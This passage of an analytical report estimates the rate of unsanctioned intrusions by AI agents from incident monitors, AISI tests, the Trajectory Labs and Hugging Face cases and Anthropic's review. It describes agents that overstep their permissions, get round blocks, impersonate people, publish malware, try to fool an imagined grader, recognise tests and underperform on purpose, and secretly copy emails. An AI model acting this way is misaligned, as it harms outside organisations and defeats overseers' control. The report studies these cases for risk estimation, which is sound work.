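Entries also vary in size. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) recorded a study of nearly 700 cases as one incident. Five months later, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) recorded more than 300 further cases as another. One mishap in 20 entries is a poor basis for estimating the monitor's total. It would imply about 950 mishaps, but a sample that small is compatible with a rate anywhere from 0.1% to 25%, and the entries aren't comparable units.

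Those 700 cases came from Shaffer Shane and his colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who look for "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that an AI's users or developers don't want. They also count behaviour that merely resembles scheming, such as ignoring an instruction. Between October 2025 and March 2026 they searched X, where people post screenshots of agents misbehaving, and collected 3,391,950 posts that matched their search terms and included an image or a link to a chat. One language model discarded all but 183,420 of these. A second, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the remaining posts from 0 to 9, and 895 scored 5 or higher. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

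A score of 5 requires clear evidence and means that a mundane explanation is less plausible than scheming or something like it. The model was instructed to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. To check its scores, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared them with those of two human reviewers on 52 posts. Agreement between the model and the reviewers' consensus was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement between the two reviewers was 0.70.

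That is a respectable result, but 52 posts are too few to validate a search for something this rare. If the model wrongly passed 0.2% of the 183,420 posts, about 370 of the 895 would be false alarms, or four in ten. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on 52 innocent posts would only show that the error rate was below about 6%. Some of the examples also rely on an agent's "admission" after its user confronted it, which is no more trustworthy than the Replit agent's claim that it panicked.

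The Centre now runs this monitoring as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the British government's AI Security Institute. It recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June. By late August it had recorded more than 1,600 incidents for the year, most of them posted by software developers, according to Eastern Eye (2026). Most incidents did little damage, though Arab 48's *تزايد حوادث فقدان السيطرة على أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that the share in the more serious categories was rising.

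The Observatory warns that its figures depend on how many people use AI tools and how willing they are to report problems (*Число сообщений о «взбесившихся ИИ-агентах» почти удвоилось за месяц*, 2026). The summer peak of 11.3 incidents a day was only slightly above the March peak of 10.5, according to Hindustan Times, but if agent activity doubles every four months, as assumed earlier, it more than doubled between the two peaks. Incidents per unit of activity would then have fallen by about half, unless people had become less inclined to post about them.

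### From counts to rates

None of these three collections records how many runs went well, so none gives an incident rate per run. Dividing the 698 incidents by the 3.39 million posts gives 0.02%, but this is a rate per post on X.

The rate of complaints about Muse should be based on the number of Meta employees who use it and would bother to post, because the two dozen complaints came from employees. Dividing by Muse's more than 10 million downloads would give about two complaints per million users, but this would be misleading because employees are a tiny fraction of those users and, according to Meta, run different versions of the product. NewCore's figures do include exposure, with two agents making 31 attempts over five days, or about three per agent per day. However, the figures are public because those two agents misbehaved, so the rate for a typical Grok Bot is probably much lower.

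A company that monitors its own coding agents can estimate these rates better, because it can count every run as well as the ones that went wrong. In an invented example, a company reviews a million runs and confirms 5,000 minor violations, 500 moderate ones and no severe ones. The rates are 0.5% for minor violations and 0.05% for moderate ones. For severe violations, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.0003%, or three in a million.

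The company would have to check the flags before computing a rate. If its monitor catches 90% of the 500 moderate violations and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 runs without a violation, it raises 450 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. Using the raw flags would put the moderate rate at 0.145%, almost three times the true figure. The result would also apply only to coding work inside that company, where agents have unusual access and are monitored.

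### Do mishaps predict intrusions?

Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because crashes are too rare to learn much from, and the two often have the same causes. A misheard instruction can put two aircraft on the same path whether or not they collide, so a rise in near misses is a reason to expect more collisions. If agent mishaps and unsanctioned intrusions shared causes in the same way, the mishap rate would be very useful for estimating the risk of intrusions, since mishaps are far more common.

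Several frameworks put everyday agent mishaps and severe loss of control on one scale. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, ranks cases in three degrees, from "deviation" to "strict" loss of control, by their severity and how hard the harm is to interrupt. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* puts isolated incidents in everyday products at level 2 and a fundamental failure of control at level 5. These scales are useful for deciding how to respond, but ranking events by severity doesn't establish that they have a common cause, or that the number of events at one level predicts the number at the next.

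The scores that Shaffer Shane and colleagues published allow a rough test. From 5 to 7, each score is about 4.2 times rarer than the one below it. The last column of the table continues that pattern.

| Score | Incidents found | Incidents expected from a steady decline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 516 | 516 |
| 6 | 152 | 122 |
| 7 | 29 | 29 |
| 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 9 | 0 | 2 |

Extrapolating from the milder cases would have given eight or nine incidents at the top two levels. There was one, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. This is some evidence against using mild incidents to predict how often severe ones occur. It isn't conclusive, because the score also reflects the quality of the evidence, and the model was instructed to be especially sceptical about scores of 7 and above.

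The opposing view is that plain errors and deliberate workarounds have different causes, and some cases support it. Antigravity erased the drive because it got a file path wrong, which helped nobody. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running in read-only mode, noted the restriction in its written reasoning, then raised its own permissions and wrote a file. A more capable agent should get fewer file paths wrong, but it may well be better at getting around restrictions. If so, the total number of mishaps could fall while the number of dangerous ones rose.

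Two other cases resemble the intrusions more closely, although neither involved a known break-in. After the maintainer of a popular programming library rejected an agent's code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. This was the only incident to score 8. In Australia, a personal agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class to make room for its user. Both agents met an obstacle and harmed an outsider while pursuing their tasks. Neither case strictly counts as a mishap or an intrusion as defined here, since the victims were not the people the agents worked for.

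Better data could show whether mishaps and intrusions have a common cause. If they do, models that make more plain errors should also bypass more restrictions, and clearer instructions should reduce both. If the causes differ, clearer instructions should prevent most errors but leave many workarounds, and an agent that finds one route blocked should look for another. Grok Bot's persistence after four refusals looks like the second pattern, though a bot that had lost track of the instruction would behave the same way.

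Sinister behaviour may also have causes other than an agent working around an obstacle to its task. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents, after a reset of its working memory, had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, so this was a near miss. OpenAI suspects the behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, but says it is uncertain. If so, counting similar near misses would be a poor way to estimate how often agents break into systems to finish a task.

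Mishap data can still contribute to a prior if the analyst breaks the rate of intrusions into parts:

rate per run = P(agent meets a block) × P(it gets round the block) × P(the block protects a third party's system)

Suppose agents meet a block in one run in 100, get around it one time in 1,000, and one in ten of the blocks they get around protects somebody else's system. The rate is then one in a million, the figure used in the first invented example. Everyday mishaps can help estimate how often agents get around blocks, provided the analyst counts only cases in which something stood in the agent's way. That excludes the Antigravity deletion and the Replit deletion, where the only barrier was an instruction. How often a block protects somebody else's system depends on the work agents are given. Whose system it protects may also affect how often agents get around it, since an agent that overrides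 its owner's settings won't necessarily attack a stranger's server.

Plain errors matter more when an outage or loss of data is unexplained. If coding agents had write access to the victim's live systems, a mishap is a serious possibility, and the investigator should read the agents' command logs alongside the record of recent changes.

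## What evaluations of dangerous capabilities and behaviour add

Reports of mishaps rarely come with a count of the runs that went well. Laboratory tests do, because whoever runs a test knows how many times they ran it. Their results can help to fill in this formula:

expected intrusions = runs with the opportunity × P(the agent attempts a break-in unasked) × P(the attempt succeeds)

A run has the opportunity if the agent has internet access and suitable tools, and if something useful for its task lies behind another organisation's security. The two probabilities split up the chance of getting round a block, which the earlier formula treated as one number. Separating them helps because agents could become much better at breaking in without becoming more inclined to try.

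Capability tests measure how often a model succeeds when told to break into a system, which helps estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds. Propensity tests measure how often a model attempts a break-in during a task that doesn't call for one. Neither can measure how many runs offer an opportunity for a break-in. That depends on what people use agents for, so the figures would have to come from the companies that run the agents.

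### What agents can do when asked

Britain's AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that agents are instructed to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. Anthropic's Claude Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, the figure was 6 of 10 by May, and Mythos had also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in about 3 of 10 attempts.

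Ten attempts is a small sample. The 95% intervals for the success rate are 7% to 65% for April and 26% to 88% for May. Two sets of ten attempts by an unchanged model would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The more important result is that the number of successes is no longer zero.

AISI has also tested whether models could copy themselves onto other computers, an ability that would make a self-directed attack much harder to stop. Its RepliBench tests from 2025 divide the task into stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's files out and keeping the copies running. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) put the best models' success rate on its self-replication tests at about 60%, up from about 5% in 2023. But these tests cover separate stages in simplified settings, so a model that passes 60% of them may still have little chance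 of completing the whole sequence.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. In one test, Astra found a way to take control of a computer when its browser opened a file. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found a sharp improvement over OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported that Astra discovered previously unknown flaws in widely used software. But Astra left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and completed none at the "elite" level.

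These results put a ceiling on the rate of intrusions, because an agent can't complete a break-in that is too hard for it. When no model could finish an attack like The Last Ones, an investigator could more or less rule out an agent as the cause of any break-in that difficult. A success rate of 60% rules out almost nothing. The rate of intrusions also depends on how often agents attempt them. If agents attempt a break-in at one opportunity in a million, raising the success rate from 30% to 60% only raises the rate of intrusions from 0.3 to 0.6 per million opportunities, and if they never attempt one, the rate stays at zero.

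The ceiling also depends on the target. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that finishes all of them 60% of the time would pass each step 98.4% of the time and complete an attack with five such steps 92% of the time. However, the agents in the Cairn campaign got into only about 8% of the real online shops they tried.

A low score shows the limit of a model's capabilities only if the model did its best. AI companies now take seriously the possibility that it didn't. For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

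### AISI's 122 runs

The best-documented propensity figure, 10 in 122, comes from tests that AISI ran in July 2026 for another purpose. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its researchers were using seven models to compare a new cyber range with an older one. The agents had to attack a simulated network and find a protected piece of data.

AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. It also disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking. The prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds but, according to OpenAI, didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules.

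In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It posed as several invented people to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

Of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions, nine involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol, so the rates for the individual models are very different.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
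| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–7% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4–15% |

The overall 8% therefore depends on how often AISI ran each model. The rate was 21% for Mythos 5 and about 1% (1 in 79) for the other models combined.

The intervals in the table assume that the runs were independent, but they were not fully so. One agent left accounts and instructions on the public internet, and later agents found and used them. If each group of five runs had in effect shared one outcome, the evidence would be closer to 2 in 24 independent runs, which has an interval of 1% to 27%.

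The ten runs also include attempts and other misconduct, such as creating false identities, that are not break-ins. AISI describes the attempts as unsuccessful and found no resulting real-world harm. Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* reports that malware written by the agents ran in at least 53 repositories (code projects) on GitHub, so the success rate depends on whether running such code counts as success. Treating 8% as the rate of intrusions leaves out the last term of the formula.

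AISI concluded that the agents acted to complete the task they had been given. By that reading, there were no self-directed attacks in 122 runs, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.5% on their rate. The bound is weak and applies only to hacking exercises like this one.

### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

AISI's next test ran entirely in a simulation, so the agents could not reach real people. It used a pre-release version of Astra, again with the cyber classifiers off. AISI reported in September that Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches a target by tampering with software the target relies on.

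Both percentages would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. If so, the 95% intervals are 17% to 44% for Astra and 1% to 17% for Sol, and a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Outside evaluators also saw Astra create false identities. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra sometimes asked for permission and carried on without human approval.

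OpenAI ranks the two models the other way round, having found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful actions in realistic browsing and office work, such as making unauthorised transactions or getting round controls. OpenAI was testing its own product, but its result may not conflict with AISI's, because AISI's percentages count completed attacks and so depend on both how often a model attempts an attack and how often it succeeds. For example, if Sol attempted the attack in 40% of runs and completed 16% of its attempts, it would score about 6%. If Astra attempted it in only 35% of runs but completed 83% of its attempts, it would score about 29%, more than four times Sol's score despite fewer attempts.

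The tasks were different too. A model might respect boundaries in office work but ignore them in a hacking exercise, in which case neither ranking would hold for all tasks. This weakens the case for relying on the ratio between two models' laboratory rates while distrusting the rates themselves. The ratio carries over to ordinary use only if both models' rates change by the same factor outside the laboratory.

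### The Trajectory Labs experiment

In October 2026, Trajectory Labs' agents probed Epoch AI's website during a test of whether agents would overstep when given an impossible task. The company left the model's built-in safeguards on, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this independently.

On 20 October the agents began looking for administrators' passwords and confidential test records on the live site. Epoch AI noticed, and set up a decoy and a message line to see what they would do. In three hours the agents made 36,411 requests to the decoy and sent 487 messages, posing as Epoch employees in some of them. Trajectory Labs discovered this when it read the agents' transcripts, and told Epoch the next morning.

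The companies then moved the tests to a local copy of the site. On 23 October some agents worked out that they were on a copy, found the real site's address and went back to it. Trajectory Labs blocked their routes to the site, but agents found others. Epoch AI agreed to further tests with internet access from 26 October, and the agents sent over 65,000 more requests. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* treats these as three separate events and reports that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs suspended its safety tests on 2 November, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*.

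This is hard to turn into a rate because accounts disagree on the number of agents. Most give about 40 for the first event, but Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* gives 80. If 40 of 40 agents probed the site, the rule of three puts the true rate above 92%. If 40 of 80 did, the interval is 39% to 61%. Both calculations assume that each agent acted independently, but the agents exchanged methods on a message board they had improvised.

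Trajectory Labs also ran agents in a closed environment with no network, and the agents disabled a mock security control in all three completed runs. With so few runs, this result is compatible with a true rate as low as 37%.

Even with this uncertainty, the rate was probably far above AISI's 8%. The instruction never to give up is the obvious explanation, though the model and task also differed. The experiment also shows that a model can make unsanctioned attempts with its normal safeguards on.

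Less extreme tasks can lead to similar behaviour. In October, Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a collection of reports on agents' activity online, described models from MiniMax, xAI and the makers of GLM trying to get past registration and bot checks during runs of public benchmarks. The investigators did not establish that any attempt succeeded. They found these cases by looking for suspicious activity, so we can't use them to estimate how often such attempts occur. The cases do make it unlikely that only one company's models behave this way.

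### Why laboratory rates don't carry over

AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the July behaviour is in other contexts. Its tests differ from ordinary use in several ways, some of which raise the estimate while others lower it.

Evaluations run without safeguards overstate the rate for customers' agents, because a classifier might stop a break-in that the model would otherwise attempt. The Trajectory Labs result is a reason not to assume this effect is very large. A filter for hacking may also miss an agent that writes a polite message under a false name. The rate for agents inside AI companies could need almost no correction, since evaluators there commonly switch the filters off too.

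Researchers also choose scenarios likely to provoke bad behaviour, which again makes the rate too high. An agent in a hacking exercise already has attack tools and a reason to look for weaknesses, whereas one booking a hotel has neither. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but that can't be the full explanation, because some of its agents broke rules even when they had the instructions to solve the challenge properly.

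Running one scenario many times can give a misleading rate for ordinary use. Suppose 1% of the situations that agents meet in ordinary use provoke unsanctioned actions in 8% of runs, and the other 99% never do. The true average is 0.08%. A laboratory that picks one situation at random and runs it 122 times will nearly always find nothing, and will underestimate the rate. About one laboratory in 100 will pick a provocative situation and get a figure near 8%, which is 100 times too high. The average across all laboratories would be right, but people mostly hear about the alarming result, so published rates will tend to be too high. A clean test on a single scenario is also less reassuring than its number of runs suggests, and more runs of the same scenario don't fix either problem.

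Models sometimes detect that they are being tested, which can bias the measured rate in either direction. The rate will be too low if a model behaves better to look safe, and too high if it attacks more readily because it treats the targets as fictional.

In the reasoning logs from AISI's runs, Mythos 5 at first thought the whole internet might be simulated, Herald Business reports. It later judged that GitHub was probably real and that its actions had real consequences, and it continued. AISI couldn't determine exactly when the agent realised that it was dealing with real people, so it's unclear how much the possibility of a simulation affected its actions at the start. But telling the agent that the targets were real probably would not have stopped it. In the Trajectory Labs case, recognising that the site was a copy led some agents to look for the live one, presumably because a copy was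 less likely to hold the answers.

Models may also behave differently when they are being graded. MINT Research's *Frontier Model Risks and Assurance* (2026) summarises an essay by the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist, who argues that models learn during training to pursue a score by any available means, mainly when they think someone is scoring them. In evaluations by the research group METR, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to extract hidden tests, but ordinary software work didn't lead to the same search for answer keys. If Nostalgebraist is right, tests create some of the behaviour they measure, and the rate found in the laboratory could be much higher than the rate in everyday work. The argument is plausible, but the Australian break-in doesn't fit it well, because that agent was doing an everyday task, collecting information on health spending.

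### Carrying 10 in 122 over to ordinary use

The size of these corrections matters more than the laboratory figure. The table below starts from AISI's 10 in 122 and applies five invented adjustments, each with a low, middle and high value. A multiplier of 0.1 cuts the rate of attempts to a tenth. The adjustment for testing can raise or lower the rate, because models might behave better or worse outside tests.

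| Adjustment | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs that offer an opportunity | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Normal safeguards | × 0.1 | × 0.3 | × 1 |
| Less provocative tasks | × 0.01 | × 0.1 | × 1 |
| No test to recognise | × 0.3 | × 1 | × 3 |
| Attempts that succeed | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| **Intrusions per run** | 1 in 14 billion | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 1,400 |
| **Intrusions in 10 million runs** | 0.0007 | 2.5 | 7,400 |

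For the middle column, 10/122 × 0.001 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 is about 0.00000025, or one in 4 million.

The answers in the low and high columns differ by a factor of 10 million. If the world records 20,000 breaches a year, unsanctioned intrusions would be about 0.01% of them in the middle column and more than a third in the high column. In the low column, there would be less than one such intrusion every 1,000 years.

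All five adjustments are unlikely to be at the same extreme at once. The widths of their ranges, in powers of ten, are 2, 1, 2, 1 and 1. If each range is a 95% interval and the errors are independent, the overall width is the square root of the sum of the squared widths, which is √11, or about 3.3 powers of ten. The estimate then runs from about one in 190 million to one in 90,000, which is still a factor of about 2,000. The errors may not be independent, though. For example, if safeguards are weaker than expected, they may fail on easy tasks as well as hard ones.

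Running AISI's test 100 times as often would barely narrow the overall range, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the adjustments. The upper end of the sampling interval around the 8% is less than four times the lower end, and including this sampling error widens the overall range only from 3.32 to 3.36 powers of ten.

A test that uses ordinary tasks would be more useful. The system card for Astra, a safety report that accompanied its release, describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex. If a simulation of that size found no attempted break-ins, the rule of three would put the rate of attempts below about one in 18,000 runs, whereas the high column above implies one in 400. The bound would apply only to work like OpenAI's, and models might still recognise the simulation. But it would not require a guess about how much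 to adjust for provocative tasks, and it would account for both how often runs offer an opportunity to break in and how often models attempt it.

The laboratory figure is most useful for breaches that might come from another laboratory. Agents in a different hacking evaluation may also have internet access, hard tasks and no classifiers, so most of the adjustments don't apply. If 8% of runs led to an attempt and 10% of attempts succeeded, 1,000 such runs would produce about eight intrusions, compared with 0.00025 from 1,000 ordinary runs in the middle column. The Hugging Face break-in, the subject of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), began in an OpenAI evaluation. If the victim of an unexplained breach holds anything that might be useful to an agent in a hacking evaluation, the investigator should find out early whether anyone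 was running one at the time.

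## Confirmed intrusions by AI companies' own agents

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is the best-documented unsanctioned intrusion so far. OpenAI published a technical report on it. Three researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. Anthropic searched its own tests for similar cases and published how many runs it checked, so we can calculate a rate from real intrusions and not just from laboratory attempts.

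### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Each agent had to use one specified flaw to break into a test program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers its products use to block hacking, to measure the most its models could do. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

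Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. According to METR, ExploitGym's developers estimate that in about 30–40% of the test programs, the specified flaw can't be used to get the flag.

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. They all downloaded software from one internal server, and some agents that were stuck noticed traces of the others there. On the evening of 8 July, one of them left a request for help on the server. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had joined this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

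Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and submitting it would have given them full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded that a grader would also read their logs and reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents' efforts to get past the check they expected did not raise their scores.

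Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool this imaginary grader. Some suggested that records of other test runs, stored on Hugging Face, might reveal how the grader worked. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that their owners had exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board. The next day agents exploited flaws in how Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets, and about 700 agents joined the attack. They ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters. Early on 12 July many agents stopped running, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

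About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents, and that it never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available with more safeguards than these agents had.

### What the agents were after

METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned getting information about the grader or access to it, and 89 mentioned task solutions or records of other agents' runs. The grader seemed to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. The agents were trying to pass a test in either case, but the difference affects which organisations investigators should consider likely targets. If METR is right, a company that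 stores old test logs or grading software could be a target even if it holds no answers.

Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher and ask for access to a dataset, reasoning that this would be manipulating a real person. Such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. METR's search found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

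These findings about motives are less certain than the facts of the break-in. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that the model had lied. Agents had also faked some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though the fakes METR found were small and obvious tests.

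### Anthropic's review

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Claude broke into real organisations in six of them.

All six runs used a test environment from Irregular, the contractor that also evaluated GPT-6 Astra. Claude's task was to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of data. Claude was told in the prompt that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

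In four of the runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the fictional one, so it broke into the real one and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run it eventually recognised that the company was real, but carried on.

In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, expecting the fictional company to install it. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable if the internet was real. It then dropped this objection, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026, which it took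 as evidence that the environment was staged.

In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

Anthropic is cautious about inferring a trend from its newest model being the one that stopped. This caution is necessary because that model was run only once, and it could easily have stopped that time even if it stops in only half of runs.

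The earliest of these incidents date from April, three months before the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called that attack "the first autonomous agent cyber attack", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* more cautiously called it the first publicly known case of its kind.

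### The rate per run

Six intrusions in 141,006 runs is about 4.3 per 100,000, or one in 23,500. To estimate the uncertainty due to chance, we can treat the count as Poisson. The 95% confidence interval for the expected number of intrusions is then 2.2 to 13.1, or 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000 runs.

That interval assumes the six runs were independent, but the four attacks on the same company clearly weren't. The table shows how the result changes if we count them differently.

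| What is counted | Number | Rate per 100,000 runs | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs that ended in an intrusion | 6 | 4.3 | 1.6–9.3 |
| Incidents | 3 | 2.1 | 0.4–6.2 |
| Underlying causes | 1 | 0.7 | 0.02–4.0 |

The single cause is the open internet connection in Irregular's environment. An analyst who started from the Gamma(1, 1,000,000) prior would now estimate one intrusion in 163,000 runs if they counted runs, one in 285,000 if they counted incidents, and one in 570,000 if they counted causes.

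Anthropic can count its first incident because another company's incident prompted its review, whereas an analyst who starts counting with the Hugging Face case has to leave that case out. But Anthropic's runs are an unusual sample. They were cybersecurity evaluations in which the model's task was to break into something, and the runs that led to intrusions lacked the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses in its products. Anthropic also doesn't say how many of the 141,006 runs had a live internet connection. If only 1% did, the intrusion rate in those runs would be about 0.4%, a hundred times the rate across all runs.

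Anthropic's rate is far below AISI's 10 in 122. Even if only one in ten of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests had led to an intrusion, AISI's rate would have been 0.8%, nearly 200 times Anthropic's. AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose and ran a few provocative scenarios many times, while Anthropic searched many varied runs. This difference supports the suspicion that the best-known laboratory figures come from situations unusually likely to provoke an attack. Anthropic's six runs show the same pattern on a smaller scale, since four came from one scenario with an unlucky name.

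Counting by agent makes OpenAI's record look much worse than Anthropic's. If "tens of thousands" means between 20,000 and 99,000, the 700 agents that attacked were between 0.7% and 3.5% of those launched, at least 160 times Anthropic's rate per run. But if we count the attack as one incident, the rate is between 1 and 5 per 100,000 agents, close to Anthropic's 2.1. I wouldn't put much weight on this similarity, because OpenAI's figure is based on a single event, and we are only looking at this batch because of that event. The rate across all of OpenAI's evaluations could be much lower.

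### From tests to ordinary use

If ordinary agents caused intrusions at Anthropic's rate per run, 10 million runs would produce about 430 intrusions, or 2% of 20,000 breaches. This estimate is almost certainly too high, because ordinary agents have safeguards and mostly do work that gives them no reason to attack anyone.

After the incident, OpenAI tested how much the safeguards matter by measuring how often a model compromises systems outside the scope of its ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, it found that running the model with the software and instructions that customers get can cut the rate to less than 1% of the original. That would reduce the 430 intrusions to about four. It also suggests that the earlier table's invented range of 0.1 to 1 for normal safeguards may have been too narrow. A multiplier of 0.01 would lower that table's middle estimate from one intrusion in 4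 million runs to one in 120 million.

However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and "can fall" may describe the best result. The Trajectory Labs agents had their built-in safeguards on when they probed Epoch AI's site.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary tasks can also lead to this behaviour. In May 2026, during training, an OpenAI agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents it couldn't open, and it tried to break through to the internet to get them. A few days later, another agent used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face login to search for a missing protein database file. Neither agent had a hacking task, but both were missing something they needed, much like the ExploitGym agents with impossible tasks.

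### Other cases

The intrusion into the Australian Medicare statistics portal in June also arose from ordinary research. It matters to investigators despite its small size, because most agents outside AI laboratories do similar work and very few take hacking tests. This table compares it with the cases above.

| Case | Had someone told the agent to attack something? | What happened when it met signs that the target was off limits? |
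| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | Yes, a test program | Most agents carried on |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, a fictional company | It carried on |
| Mythos 5 | Yes, a fictional company | It decided the signs were part of the test |
| Anthropic's research model | Yes, a fictional company | It stopped, after breaking in |
| Australian portal | No | It got round the blocks |

The record also includes a fourth Anthropic incident, disclosed in September, and the attacks during security tests at Google and Meta.

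In October 2026, a security researcher's ARTEX agent accidentally breached WorkOS. The case is borderline because the researcher had set an attack tool running, so the breach could be classed as a human-directed attack that went astray. Anthropic's three incidents are similar, since Anthropic had told its agents to attack something and they hit the wrong target. An analyst who excludes WorkOS for that reason should exclude those three too. I would count all four as incidents caused by AI systems acting on their own, because nobody chose the victims. But WorkOS doesn't belong in a count of intrusions by AI companies' own agents, because it involved an outside researcher's tool.

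OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity, and California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times. Both numbers are much larger than the number of confirmed intrusions, but neither is a count of intrusions. OpenAI's description of the affected third parties covers more than break-ins, so some of the notified organisations may not have been broken into.

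California's figure is an allegation, and a company can lose control of an agent without any outside victim. OpenAI's account of the months around the Hugging Face attack includes several events that could count as a loss of control. Agents got onto the internet without permission in May, took over the internal software server in June, took over the rebuilt server in July, and gained administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July. The servers and cluster belonged to OpenAI, so under the definitions used here, the takeovers were agent mishaps, not unsanctioned intrusions.

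### Why the cases can't simply be added up

The total depends heavily on the unit. Here are the three best-documented groups of cases.

| | Agents or runs | Incidents | Underlying causes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | About 700 | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic's review | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Australian portal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | About 710 | 5 | 3 |
| 95% interval if all were independent | 660–760 | 1.6–11.7 | 0.6–8.8 |

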